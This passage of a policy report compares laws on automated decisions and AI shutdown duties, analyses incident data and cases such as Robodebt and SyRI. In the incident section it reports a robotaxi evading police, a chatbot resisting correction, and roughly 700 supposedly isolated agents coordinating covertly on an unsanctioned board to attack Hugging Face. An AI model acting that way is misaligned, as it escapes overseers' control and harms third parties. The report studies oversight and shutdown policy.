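Campaigners such as the Open Rights Group objected that the Act moves the burden from organisations, which had to justify automation in advance, to individuals, who have to complain afterward. This is a fair description, and the burden will fall mostly on the people least likely to complain. Another objection is that the Act lets a minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. A minister could use that power to rule out rubber-stamping or to accept some form of it.

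### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed its own changes on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Digital Omnibus is a package that would amend several EU digital laws to simplify them, and it would rewrite Article 22 in two ways.

The more visible change is to the opening words, which would state that an organisation may make solely automated decisions "only where" one of the three exceptions applies, instead of giving a person the right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that this abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions. The objection to this wording seems overstated, because "only where" still rules out such decisions in all other cases, and the Court of Justice already reads Article 22 as a prohibition. But judges do give some weight to how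 a right is worded, and people can claim a right more easily when they can point to a text that grants it.

The change to the contract exception would have more practical effect. The exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means", so a lender could rely on it even if an employee could have read the application. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi argues that companies could then justify automation simply because their business model depends on it. She is probably right, since "necessary" would mean little more than that the decision has to be made somehow. The safeguards would remain, so a refused applicant could still ask for human intervention afterward. The change would bring the EU fairly close to the British position, but only for contracts.

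The Commission says it aims to provide legal certainty and lower compliance costs. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, said at a privacy conference in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). Industry groups welcomed the clarification because authorities' strict reading of "necessary" had discouraged companies from automating at all.

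Member states have been less enthusiastic. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the new structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, again begins the article with the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But the draft's preamble appears to keep the Commission's point that a company may automate a contract decision that a person could also make. If that sentence stays in the final text, courts could use it to loosen the contract exception even though the article is largely unchanged. Some business lobbyists, however, have complained that the Council's version is practically the same as current law.

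EU governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's detailed summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists changes on research, breach notification and cookies but none on automated decisions. Talks with the Parliament can start only when its members have settled their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 remains in force unchanged until the governments and the Parliament agree.

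Another part of the package could weaken the right indirectly. People often learn that software made a decision about them only by asking an organisation for their data, as the Uber drivers did. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests from people who "abuse" this right of access by using it for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber and Ola had made a similar argument against the drivers' requests, and lost. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study that found the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The Council's May draft is milder because the organisation would have to demonstrate an abusive intention. However, its examples of abuse include requests intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and an employer facing a lawsuit might well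 try to describe a worker's request that way.

### California's privacy rules

California started later and has no general prohibition. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy act, adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Before using the technology for such a decision, a business must give notice, and people can opt out or ask how the system reached its result.

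The opt-out lets people refuse an automated decision before it is made, which Article 22 does not clearly allow. But a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it provides a human appeal instead. The reviewer must understand the system's output, consider what the person submits and have the authority to overturn the decision. The business chooses which to offer, so an applicant cannot insist on both. Other exceptions cover some decisions on hiring, admissions, pay and the allocation of work.

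The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its draft regulations before adopting them, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The earlier version applied to technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision. The final version applies only if the technology replaces the decision-maker and no human is involved. The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions.

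Its reasons were to simplify implementation for businesses, to focus on riskier uses and to match the laws of other jurisdictions more closely, including the GDPR. Many businesses had asked for a narrower definition, and Governor Gavin Newsom had warned the agency in April 2025 that its draft could damage the state's position in technology. The agency says it may revisit the definitions.

The agency defined human involvement more precisely than most legislatures have. A reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it alongside other relevant information, and be able to change the decision. Someone who clicks "confirm" on a screen of refusals does not meet this test. A business can still avoid the rules by employing reviewers who do, and encouraging this is arguably the rules' purpose.

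Two of the deletions are harder to defend. The draft would have required businesses to notify people after an adverse decision, but the final rules do not. A person who clicked past the notice before applying may therefore never learn that she can appeal. The agency also dropped a requirement that businesses evaluate the need for human involvement when they assess a system's risks, which would have been one of the few rules making a company consider the question before anyone complained.

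### Dismissal by software

California's legislature has gone further for employees. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. He vetoed its predecessor, SB 7, in October 2025, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists the veto as sustained on 2 March 2026.

Newsom objected that SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools, Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. He also disliked its limits on using customer ratings, and wanted to see how the privacy agency's rules worked first. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote both bills, narrowed the new one, SB 947. SB 7 would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, for independent contractors as well as employees, according to the National Law Review's *The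 Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. SB 947 covers only the discipline and dismissal of employees, and requires notice only after the decision.

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces in full, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the output using the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files, witness interviews or customer reviews. The employer may not use output that this person cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that software was the main basis for the decision and give the name of someone to contact. The employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

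This improves on Article 22 because it covers decisions made mostly by a machine, even if a person took part. It also makes the review compulsory, which protects employees who would never have asked for one. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

The law has considerable gaps, though. It doesn't define "primarily", and the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts litigation over the word's meaning. A reviewer may corroborate a result with the data that produced it, so if a warehouse scanner wrongly recorded an employee as idle for two hours, the reviewer can confirm this from the scanner's log. The employee gets a contact for "more information" but no right to give her side or to appeal. The penalty is $500 per violation, and the Labor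 Commissioner or a public prosecutor enforces the law. A collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way can waive the law.

It also would not help most drivers like Uber's, because California treats app-based drivers as independent contractors. The EU's stricter 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, whether or not the worker is an employee. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. For platform workers, the directive comes closer than any of the other laws to the coalition's "final determination made by a person".

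### One refused loan

A woman applies online for a loan. A credit agency has wrongly attached a former flatmate's unpaid debt to her file, which lowers her score. The lender relies heavily on the score, and its software refuses her without any employee seeing the application.

| Rule | Can she insist on a person before the refusal? | What can she demand afterward? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Guidelines | Yes on a literal reading, but the memorandum excuses cases where this is impractical | A human assessment if the system "fails", with no authority to enforce it |
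| GDPR Article 22 | Only if the lender has no valid exception | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and contest the refusal, and an explanation |
| UK Act of 2025 | No, unless the lender uses sensitive data without meeting stricter conditions | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest it |
| California's privacy rules | Only if the lender offers an opt-out instead of an appeal, and the rules apply to her data at all | An explanation, and a human appeal if the lender chose to offer one |

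In the EU, the lender would probably claim that automation was necessary for the contract, or ask for her explicit consent on the application form. She could contest that, but it would be quicker to ask for a person, explain about the flatmate and have him review the application. Because of the SCHUFA ruling, she could also demand an explanation and human intervention from the credit agency. A separate GDPR right would let her have the agency correct its record of the debt, which she would need to do before applying to another lender.

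In Britain she could make nearly the same demands of the lender, but she would have no grounds to argue that it should not have automated the decision. If its appeal process worked, she would therefore have nothing to complain about to the regulator.

California's rules list lending as a significant decision, but the state's privacy act exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law covers, which includes most of what a household borrower gives a lender. The act also largely exempts credit reports. The privacy agency removed a reminder of these exemptions from its definition because it thought the act was clear enough. The woman would therefore probably have no right to a human appeal for her car loan. She might have one if she were borrowing for a business, for example as a self-employed plumber buying a van, because the federal law covers only personal and household finance.

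Other federal laws would still require the lender to give her the main reasons for the refusal and the credit agency to investigate a disputed debt, normally within 30 days. These laws don't require a person to reconsider the loan. But for a mistake like this one, they may help her more than a reviewer who sees the same wrong score, and Huq would presumably consider them the better kind of remedy.

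Suppose an employee had clicked "approve" on her refusal along with two hundred others that morning. Taken literally, the Guidelines' second clause would allow this. Under the other three sets of rules, the refusal would very likely still count as solely automated, as long as she could find out what the employee had done. That would be difficult, because the refusal letter would look the same however the decision was made.

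If instead a trained loan officer had spent twenty minutes on the application, accepted the score and refused her, none of the four would entitle her to a review. The flatmate's debt would still be on her file, and she would have had no chance to mention it. The EU has recently closed this gap for consumer loans. Under a 2023 directive, whose national implementing laws were due to apply from 20 November 2026, a refused borrower can get an explanation and a review from a person whenever the lender's assessment "involves" automated processing, even if an employee made the decision.

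## How often harmful AI systems are stopped, and by whom

A borrower who is refused a loan may get it after a review, but the lender's software will keep scoring everyone else. If it keeps making the same mistake, somebody has to stop it. Advocates of a legal duty to shut down harmful systems expect institutions to wait too long without one. Researchers have collected cases of harmful systems and recorded how each one ended, which gives some evidence on whether the advocates are right.

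### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of alleged harms and near harms that would not have happened without an AI system. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the database, which is modelled on aviation safety registries. The copy he took in May 2026 held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his method and coded the other 1,400. He excluded 187 of those because the AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

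Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first reading, working from the same written instructions and news reports without seeing each other's answers. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether somebody could have stopped it. Where they disagreed, Perez decided some cases himself and settled others by rules he had fixed in advance. When a case was still too close to call, he chose the answer that counted against his own thesis, for example by assuming that the system had been stopped.

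Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%. In the other 241, a private institution such as the developer withdrew the system in 76 cases, a government agency or executive ordered a stop in 58, a court did so in 41, and a platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, or "kill switch," stopped it in only 32.

These figures suggest that voluntary withdrawal is fairly rare. Private institutions stopped about 6% of the harmful systems, and courts and agencies together stopped more. Some of the private institutions were under heavy pressure. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, but by then Tay was publicly posting racist and antisemitic messages.

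The 80% includes some institutions that did act, because Perez does not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley, and the mall docked its robots within days. He codes this as no stop. But he does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The difference is hard to see, since both withdrawals came too late for the first victim but protected other people later. The share of the 972 incidents in which the institution never withdrew the harmful system must therefore be lower than 80%.

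### Missing law and missing technology

Stopping the system was possible in principle in every incident. In 340 of the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped, somebody could have stopped it. Perez judged that in another 506 the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to use them or to make the operator do so, and that in the remaining 126 the technology to stop the system did not exist yet.

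His example of missing authority is the COMPAS risk score. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but the courts that heard the challenges left it in use, and no other body had a procedure for withdrawing it. His example of missing technology is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry, killing the Tesla's driver, because the cameras did not distinguish the lorry from a bright sky.

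The missing element varied with the kind of harm and the kind of system. It was legal in 92% of economic cases, 90% of societal cases and 83% of informational cases, but in only 20% of physical cases. It was legal in 87% of cases involving ordinary tools, but in only 14% of those involving agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. A new legal duty to stop would therefore help most with software that scores and sorts people. It would do little for robots, self-driving cars and AI agents unless it also required companies to build a way to stop them.

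The overall figure of 506 to 126 is much less secure than the count of stops. Perez instructed the models to treat deepfakes and similar AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that victims mainly lack a right to have it taken down. Both models invoked this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Someone who thinks the real obstacle is the lack of a reliable technical filter could add those 249 to the 126, which would leave only 257 of the 632 gaps (41%) as legal and reverse the finding. Perez acknowledges that the result depends heavily on how he classified such content.

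It is also hard to distinguish cases where somebody neglected to stop a system from cases where nobody could compel a stop. If a company could switch off its own harmful system but no law obliges it to, one coder might say that a stop was available, and another that the authority to require it was missing. The two models disagreed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. The disagreement matters for deciding what kind of law to write, but less for judging whether institutions act unprompted, because the company left the system running in either case.

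### How far to trust the figures

Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. The models can also make the same mistake. When Perez re-examined 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, he changed the coding of five. These problems have little effect on the main finding. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% had no stop, and if the contested cases had been decided the other way, the overall share would have been about 86%.

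The judgements about feasibility are weaker also because they concern what could have happened, and news reports seldom describe who had access to a server or what a contract allowed.

The database is probably a larger source of error than the coding. It contains only reported incidents, and half of them date from 2024 or later. Public harms such as deepfakes are more likely to be recorded than a faulty score in a benefits office. A company that notices a fault and withdraws the system the next day may never appear in it. The database includes near harms, so it captures some early stops, but nobody knows how many it misses. The 80% is therefore good evidence that few publicly known AI harms end with somebody interrupting the system, but it does not show how often institutions stop failing systems in general.

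The incidents also give little sign that the termination obligation, as worded in the Universal Guidelines, would often apply. Perez found only two in which a system resisted attempts to stop it. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept raising the same political topic in unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. More autonomous systems were stopped more often, in 32% of incidents involving agentic systems compared with 18% of those involving ordinary tools. The difference may reflect wariness about autonomous machines or the greater danger they pose, but the classification of autonomy was one of the least reliable parts of the coding.

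### Why governments cancel systems

For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab looked for automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. They asked experts and searched news reports and official documents in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, mostly during 2020, and found 61. More than half were in policing and justice, where many of the decisions to pause or cancel concerned facial recognition, and 12 were in welfare and benefits.

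In 31 of the 61 cases, governments cancelled a system after putting it into use. Another 12 systems ended during development or after a trial. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoria that officials imposed in advance, though some of the police forces may already have been experimenting with the systems.

The most common factor was the government's doubt about whether the system worked, which played a part in 31 cases. Criticism or protest from civil society played a part in 26, critical reporting in 24 and legal action in 19. In nine of the legal cases, city councils passed bans. The other ten were legal challenges, eight of which had succeeded when the researchers finished. The factors overlap. For example, an agency that loses a lawsuit may also conclude that its system did not work.

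These results are more encouraging than Perez's. Some governments dropped systems without a court's involvement. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested PRECOBS, software that predicts burglaries, for about four years, commissioned an outside review and decided not to keep using it. New Zealand's social development minister dropped a plan to score children for their risk of being abused after critics raised concerns.

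Both of these systems were still in trials or planning. Stopping a system in full use usually took an official review or a legal challenge, which ended 18 of the 31 systems that governments cancelled after implementation. For two years, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. Some of the people it wrongly accused went bankrupt or lost their homes before federal pressure and a federal lawsuit ended the automated accusations. In 2017 the state legislature passed a law requiring people rather than software to make these assessments.

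The sample cannot show how often governments cancel failing systems, because Redden and colleagues looked only for cancellations. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) comes closer because it includes failed campaigns. It examined 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms in the public and private sectors and found that the owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms. Among those still in use was one that Jordan used to allocate cash to poor families. But the researchers chose their cases for variety and good documentation, so these figures do not show how often such campaigns succeed in general.

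In the campaigns that Johnson and colleagues describe, somebody first has to discover that an algorithm exists and harms people, then gather evidence, publicise it and get the algorithm's owner to respond, often several times over, before the owner decides whether to abandon it. This took anywhere from hours to years. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people on Medicaid received, and nobody in the state government could explain why. Ending its use took three years and a state court ruling. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the decision to abandon an algorithm is made from above, usually after demands from below. They relied on public sources, which may leave out private motives such as pressure from shareholders.

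### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which drew repeated warnings, compared the income that welfare recipients had declared with the annual figures their employers had given the tax office. If the two did not match and the recipient could not explain the difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly across the period it covered and calculated a debt.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have claimed benefits while working. The law based entitlement on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so averaging could not prove that she owed anything.

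A royal commission investigated the Robodebt scheme in 2022 and 2023. Most of the dates below come from the overview of its report, which Tasmanian Times reproduced in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the social services department advise that averaging may conflict with the law | The proposal that goes to Cabinet does not mention averaging and says that no new law is necessary |
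| December 2016 | The media report wrong debts, and the welfare council ACOSS writes to the minister | Ministers defend the scheme |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks about legality | The department gives him a new in-house opinion that supports averaging, and his report does not challenge it |
| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members set aside debts because averaging proves nothing | Officials correct those cases and go on averaging |
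| August 2018 | Outside solicitors draft advice that the method is not permissible | Nobody has the draft finalised or acts on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advise, in a claimant's lawsuit, that the debt has no legal basis | Officials recalculate her debt as nil, hoping to end the case |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot establish a debt | The minister ends the practice on 19 November |

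The scheme stopped about five years after the first legal warning and almost three years after the public outcry began. ACOSS's *‘Shameful chapter’* adds that the council had been urging the government to suspend it since the start of that outcry. During the last delay, between July and November 2019, the government issued more than 52,000 unlawful debt notices, according to JURIST's *Australia royal commission* (2023).

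Lawsuits forced the change, but no judge shut the system down. Deanna Amato challenged a debt of A$2,754 that the government had raised after sending letters to her old address. Victoria Legal Aid explains that the government conceded its calculation was unlawful, and the Federal Court then made orders that both sides had agreed to. The court made the orders on 27 November, eight days after the minister's announcement. Who made the final decision is disputed. InQld's *Ex-minister tells inquiry he defended robodebt policy even when he had doubts* (2023) reports that Renee Leon, then head of the human services department, said she had to end averaging herself because the government kept delaying. The minister, Stuart Robert, blamed the department for holding on to the legal advice.

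Perez codes Robodebt as a case in which a stop was available and used, by a court. This is defensible because the lawsuits led to the advice that ended the scheme. But that stop took years, so the share of harmful systems stopped promptly is smaller than his 20% of incidents with a stop.

The termination obligation would never have applied to Robodebt, because its officials always had control and could end averaging by deciding to, as they eventually did. The scheme's arithmetic was also so simple that some people would not call it AI. EPIC's wider reading fits much better because it covers systems that an assessment has found unfair, though somebody would have had to make the assessment. The OECD's trigger fits too, but the OECD only asks that it be possible to stop a system, and officials could always have stopped Robodebt.

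The right to human determination might have done more. Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined about 20,000 mismatches a year, contacting recipients and, if necessary, asking employers for details. The new scheme's savings depended on removing most of that work. An officer who had to decide each case on evidence could hardly have upheld so many debts. Review on request helped much less, because the tribunal overturned some debts but officials ignored its reasoning in other cases. The government later repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

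### SyRI

The Dutch system SyRI, short for "system risk indication", combined records from different public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Officials devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). The Dutch data protection authority and the Council of State, which reviews draft laws, raised objections in 2014, before the rules took effect.

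Civil-society organisations led by NJCM, a Dutch association of human rights lawyers, took the government to court in 2018. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty and human rights, submitted a brief that warned of the threat to the poorest. On 5 February 2020 the court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life (The Hague District Court, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). SyRI then ended, almost six years after the first objections.

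Commentators disagree about what the court ordered. A note by the American Society of International Law (ASIL) describes the judgment as an order to stop using SyRI. Bouter (2020), a Dutch legal blogger, objects that the court only declared certain provisions non-binding, so officials could still use the system and the victory was a sham. Bouter seems to be right about the wording but wrong that officials could still use the system, because a government needs a legal basis to combine people's private records, and the judgment removed it.

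The termination obligation would not have covered SyRI either, because nobody suggested that officials had lost control of it. The Guidelines' ban on secret profiling comes closer to covering it, but SyRI was not secret in the plainest sense because a published law provided for the system, even though people could not see how it assessed them. SyRI ended because it violated an ordinary human right that the government already had a duty to respect, and because organisations with lawyers spent two years enforcing that right on behalf of people who mostly did not know the system had examined them.

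### The victim stops the system

Perez's copy of the database is two months too old to include the intrusion that Hugging Face stopped in July 2026, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI's agents. METR, an independent evaluator, later reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was supposed to have isolated had been communicating unnoticed through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

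Of the three cases, this is the only one the termination obligation might cover. The agents pursued aims that nobody at OpenAI had approved, in a place where they should not have been. But the clause requires that human control be "no longer possible", and OpenAI could presumably have cut the agents off from their model at any time if it had known what they were doing. On a strict reading, OpenAI had lost track of the agents but could still control them. The looser wording of the October 2018 draft would have fitted this case better.

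The clause also addresses only the institution that set up the system. Hugging Face had the evidence but could only defend its own computers, and could not prevent the agents from attacking somebody else. A useful duty would include monitoring agents closely enough to notice that they have left. California made a related argument when it sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

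### Records that would settle the matter

Nobody can calculate how often institutions stop failing systems, because nobody knows how many failing systems there are. A public register of systems in use would supply that number, at least for governments. Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York already had registers when Redden and colleagues called for every level of government to keep one. For this purpose, a register would have to keep its entries after systems are retired, because otherwise the failed systems would be the first to disappear from it.

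Each system's retirement should also produce a report. Redden and colleagues suggest asking at what stage a cancelled system ended, how long it stayed in place after people raised concerns, and what it took to stop it. The answers would show whether an agency acted on the first complaint or waited for a court. For Robodebt, getting those answers took a royal commission with 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 documents.

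An agency reporting on itself could leave out embarrassing details, as the Cabinet proposal left out income averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that the government consider setting up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that agencies using them open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts.

For private companies, the nearest equivalent is incident reporting. California gives developers 15 days to report certain incidents, from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours, and the EU sets deadlines of two to 15 days. None of the three publishes the reports, as Perez points out, though California issues an anonymised annual summary. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, and some details would help attackers. But regulators could publish when a company first learned of a problem, when it stopped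 the system and whether anyone had ordered it to, without explaining how the fault worked. They would also need reports of harms that a company averted by stopping early, because these cases are the most likely to be missing from the AI Incident Database.

If such records showed that most operators stop within days of a credible warning, a duty to stop would add little except for the worst operators. If the typical delay were closer to Robodebt's, the case for a duty would be strong. That duty would have to apply when there is evidence of harm or illegality, because one triggered only by loss of control would not cover almost any of these systems.

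Some useful records already exist and only need publishing. Australia's tribunal did not publish the first-level decisions that rejected averaging, which made it easier for officials to treat each one as an isolated case. The commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions when they involve significant conclusions of law, so that claimants can cite rulings from other people's cases.

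## Laws and government orders to shut AI systems down

Perez examined harmful systems that nobody had stopped and most often judged that the legal authority to stop them was missing, although the technical means existed. A law can require developers to build systems that people can stop, require whoever runs a system to stop it under certain conditions, or let a public official order a stop. Any of these can exist without the others. For example, a hospital may be able to switch off an AI system but have no obligation to do so, and a minister may have the power to order a shutdown that no company has prepared for.

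The termination obligation in the Universal Guidelines falls on the operator. It presupposes that the operator can stop the system, and it gives governments no power to order a shutdown.

### Seven binding laws out of forty

Perez surveyed forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including statutes, international texts, technical standards and company policies. He found that seven of them contain binding rules about stopping a system or service.

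| Law | Must it be possible to stop the system? | Must the operator stop it? | Can the state order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes, if it is high-risk | Yes, on finding a risk or a breach | It can order withdrawal or recall |
| California's AI Transparency Act (2024) | No | A provider must revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labelling of AI content | No, but public lawyers can sue the customer |
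| China's rules on generative AI (2023) | No | It must stop generating and spreading illegal content | It can suspend the service |
| China's rules on human-like AI services (2026) | No | It must limit or stop the service on discovering a major security threat | It can suspend or end the service |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (2020) | Recommended only | Only when an official asks | Yes, to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
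| Korea's Framework Act on AI (2026) | Not expressly | Not expressly | It can order an end to a breach of safety duties |
| Vietnam's Law on AI (2026) | Not expressly | It must fix, suspend or recall the system after a serious incident | It can require suspension or recall |

The low count is partly due to which instruments he included. Thirteen of the forty are very similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or company commitments, which were unlikely to be legally binding. If the chatbot laws are counted as one and only national and regional instruments are kept, seven of sixteen are binding.

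The content of the seven laws is better evidence that there is little law on shutting AI systems down. Perez finds that only the EU's AI Act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others cut off a service or somebody's use of it. California's law is about labelling. If a customer modifies a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the company must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the original system keeps running for everyone else. The Chinese rules are mainly about controlling information.

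Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility for serious incidents most completely. Deployers must report the incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can require a suspension when necessary. For systems already running when the law took effect, the authority can also act before any incident if there is a risk of serious harm, but only during a transition period of 12 to 18 months.

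None of the seven specifies the order in which to stop a system's parts, and hardly any cover what records to keep or when the system may restart. The order matters because shutting down an agent's program does not undo what the agent has already started, as with the retailer's unwanted stock. Perez also found that no law in force covers the servers, chips or power supply behind an agent. No law requires the companies that control an agent's different parts to act together.

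Most of the laws also let the regulated company judge whether the trigger has occurred. Perez found only two risk-based triggers that do not depend on the company's judgement: Korea's for imminent harm and Vietnam's transitional one.

### Korea's emergency shutdown

Korea's legislature adopted an emergency shutdown provision in 2020. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user of intelligent technology to activate an emergency shutdown if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

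This trigger is broader than the termination obligation's because it covers dangerous systems that their operators fully control. It also comes earlier, since it doesn't require that anyone has been hurt. But the science minister can only recommend that companies install a shutdown function, so a company that receives a request might have no quick way to comply and could plead this as good cause for not complying. Perez finds it hard to see how the power would work in an emergency, because any agency head can make the request and no dedicated body supports its use.

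Korea's newer act, in force since January 2026, requires people to oversee high-impact AI but does not mention an off switch. After an investigation, the science minister can order a company to end a violation, but this process is too slow for an emergency. The act refers to the older shutdown provision only once, to fund research into how to implement it. This suggests the power has existed for six years without a settled method for using it.

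### The EU's stop button

The EU's AI Act contains all three kinds of rule. Most of these rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider, usually the developer, must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that stops it in a safe state.

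The Act does not define a safe state, so the manufacturer has to work out what it means. For a hospital's patient monitor, it might mean sounding an alarm and handing over to the nurses. Still, the requirement improves on the termination obligation, which does not provide for a safe handover.

The EU AI Act requires organisations to stop using an AI system in some cases. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system and inform the supplier and the national authority if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk, including to fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions. A provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate".

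Under the EU AI Act, a national authority that finds a system both risky and unlawful can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days, and can impose the measure if the operator does not act. It can also require changes to a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. No public authority can press a system's stop button itself, but the Act defines recall to include disabling a system already in use, so an authority can eventually get a running system switched off. The authority must evaluate the system first, so this power is poorly suited to emergencies.

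The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez found no other binding provision that applies to the model itself rather than only to applications built on it.

The Act can also require one company to stop a system that another company controls. If a recruitment agency puts its own brand on a developer's software for screening applicants, the agency becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, but the developer may still run the software on its servers. The developer must cooperate and give the agency reasonable technical access, but Perez points out that the Act directs this help towards proving compliance before launch, not towards stopping the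 system.

The city's biased benefits model would very probably count as high-risk under the AI Act. Staff could stop the model, and the office would have to suspend it once the office had reason to think it endangered claimants' rights. None of the governmental principles plainly required suspension. A claimant could also complain to the national authority, but the authority only has to take her complaint into account. The duty to suspend is weakened because the office itself decides whether there is a risk.

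She would also have to wait, because in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26, which had been due to apply from 2 August that year. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, systems that public authorities already use have until August 2030 to comply. Regulators have had powers to act against dangerous high-risk systems since August 2026, but they have less to enforce until the duties begin.

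The Act's outright bans have applied since February 2025 and cover practices including certain kinds of social scoring. Operators must end a banned use even if they have full control of the system. In this respect, the bans resemble the Guidelines' ban on general-purpose scores for citizens more than the termination obligation.

### A rule for American federal agencies

The clearest duty in the United States to stop using AI systems applies to the federal government, and it is not among Perez's forty instruments. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, told them to adopt minimum safeguards by 1 December 2024 for AI that affects people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The safeguards included an impact assessment, testing in realistic conditions, continuing monitoring and, where practicable, consideration by a human for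 people harmed by a decision.

The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but still requires agencies to safely discontinue any use of "high-impact" AI that does not meet a revised list of safeguards. Agencies had a year to document compliance.

Under this duty, an agency that cannot show it tested a system must stop using it. Nobody has to prove that the system has harmed anyone or that humans have lost control of it. A comparable rule in Australia would have made Robodebt much harder to continue, because officials would have needed to commission an assessment of income averaging, which they were anxious to avoid.

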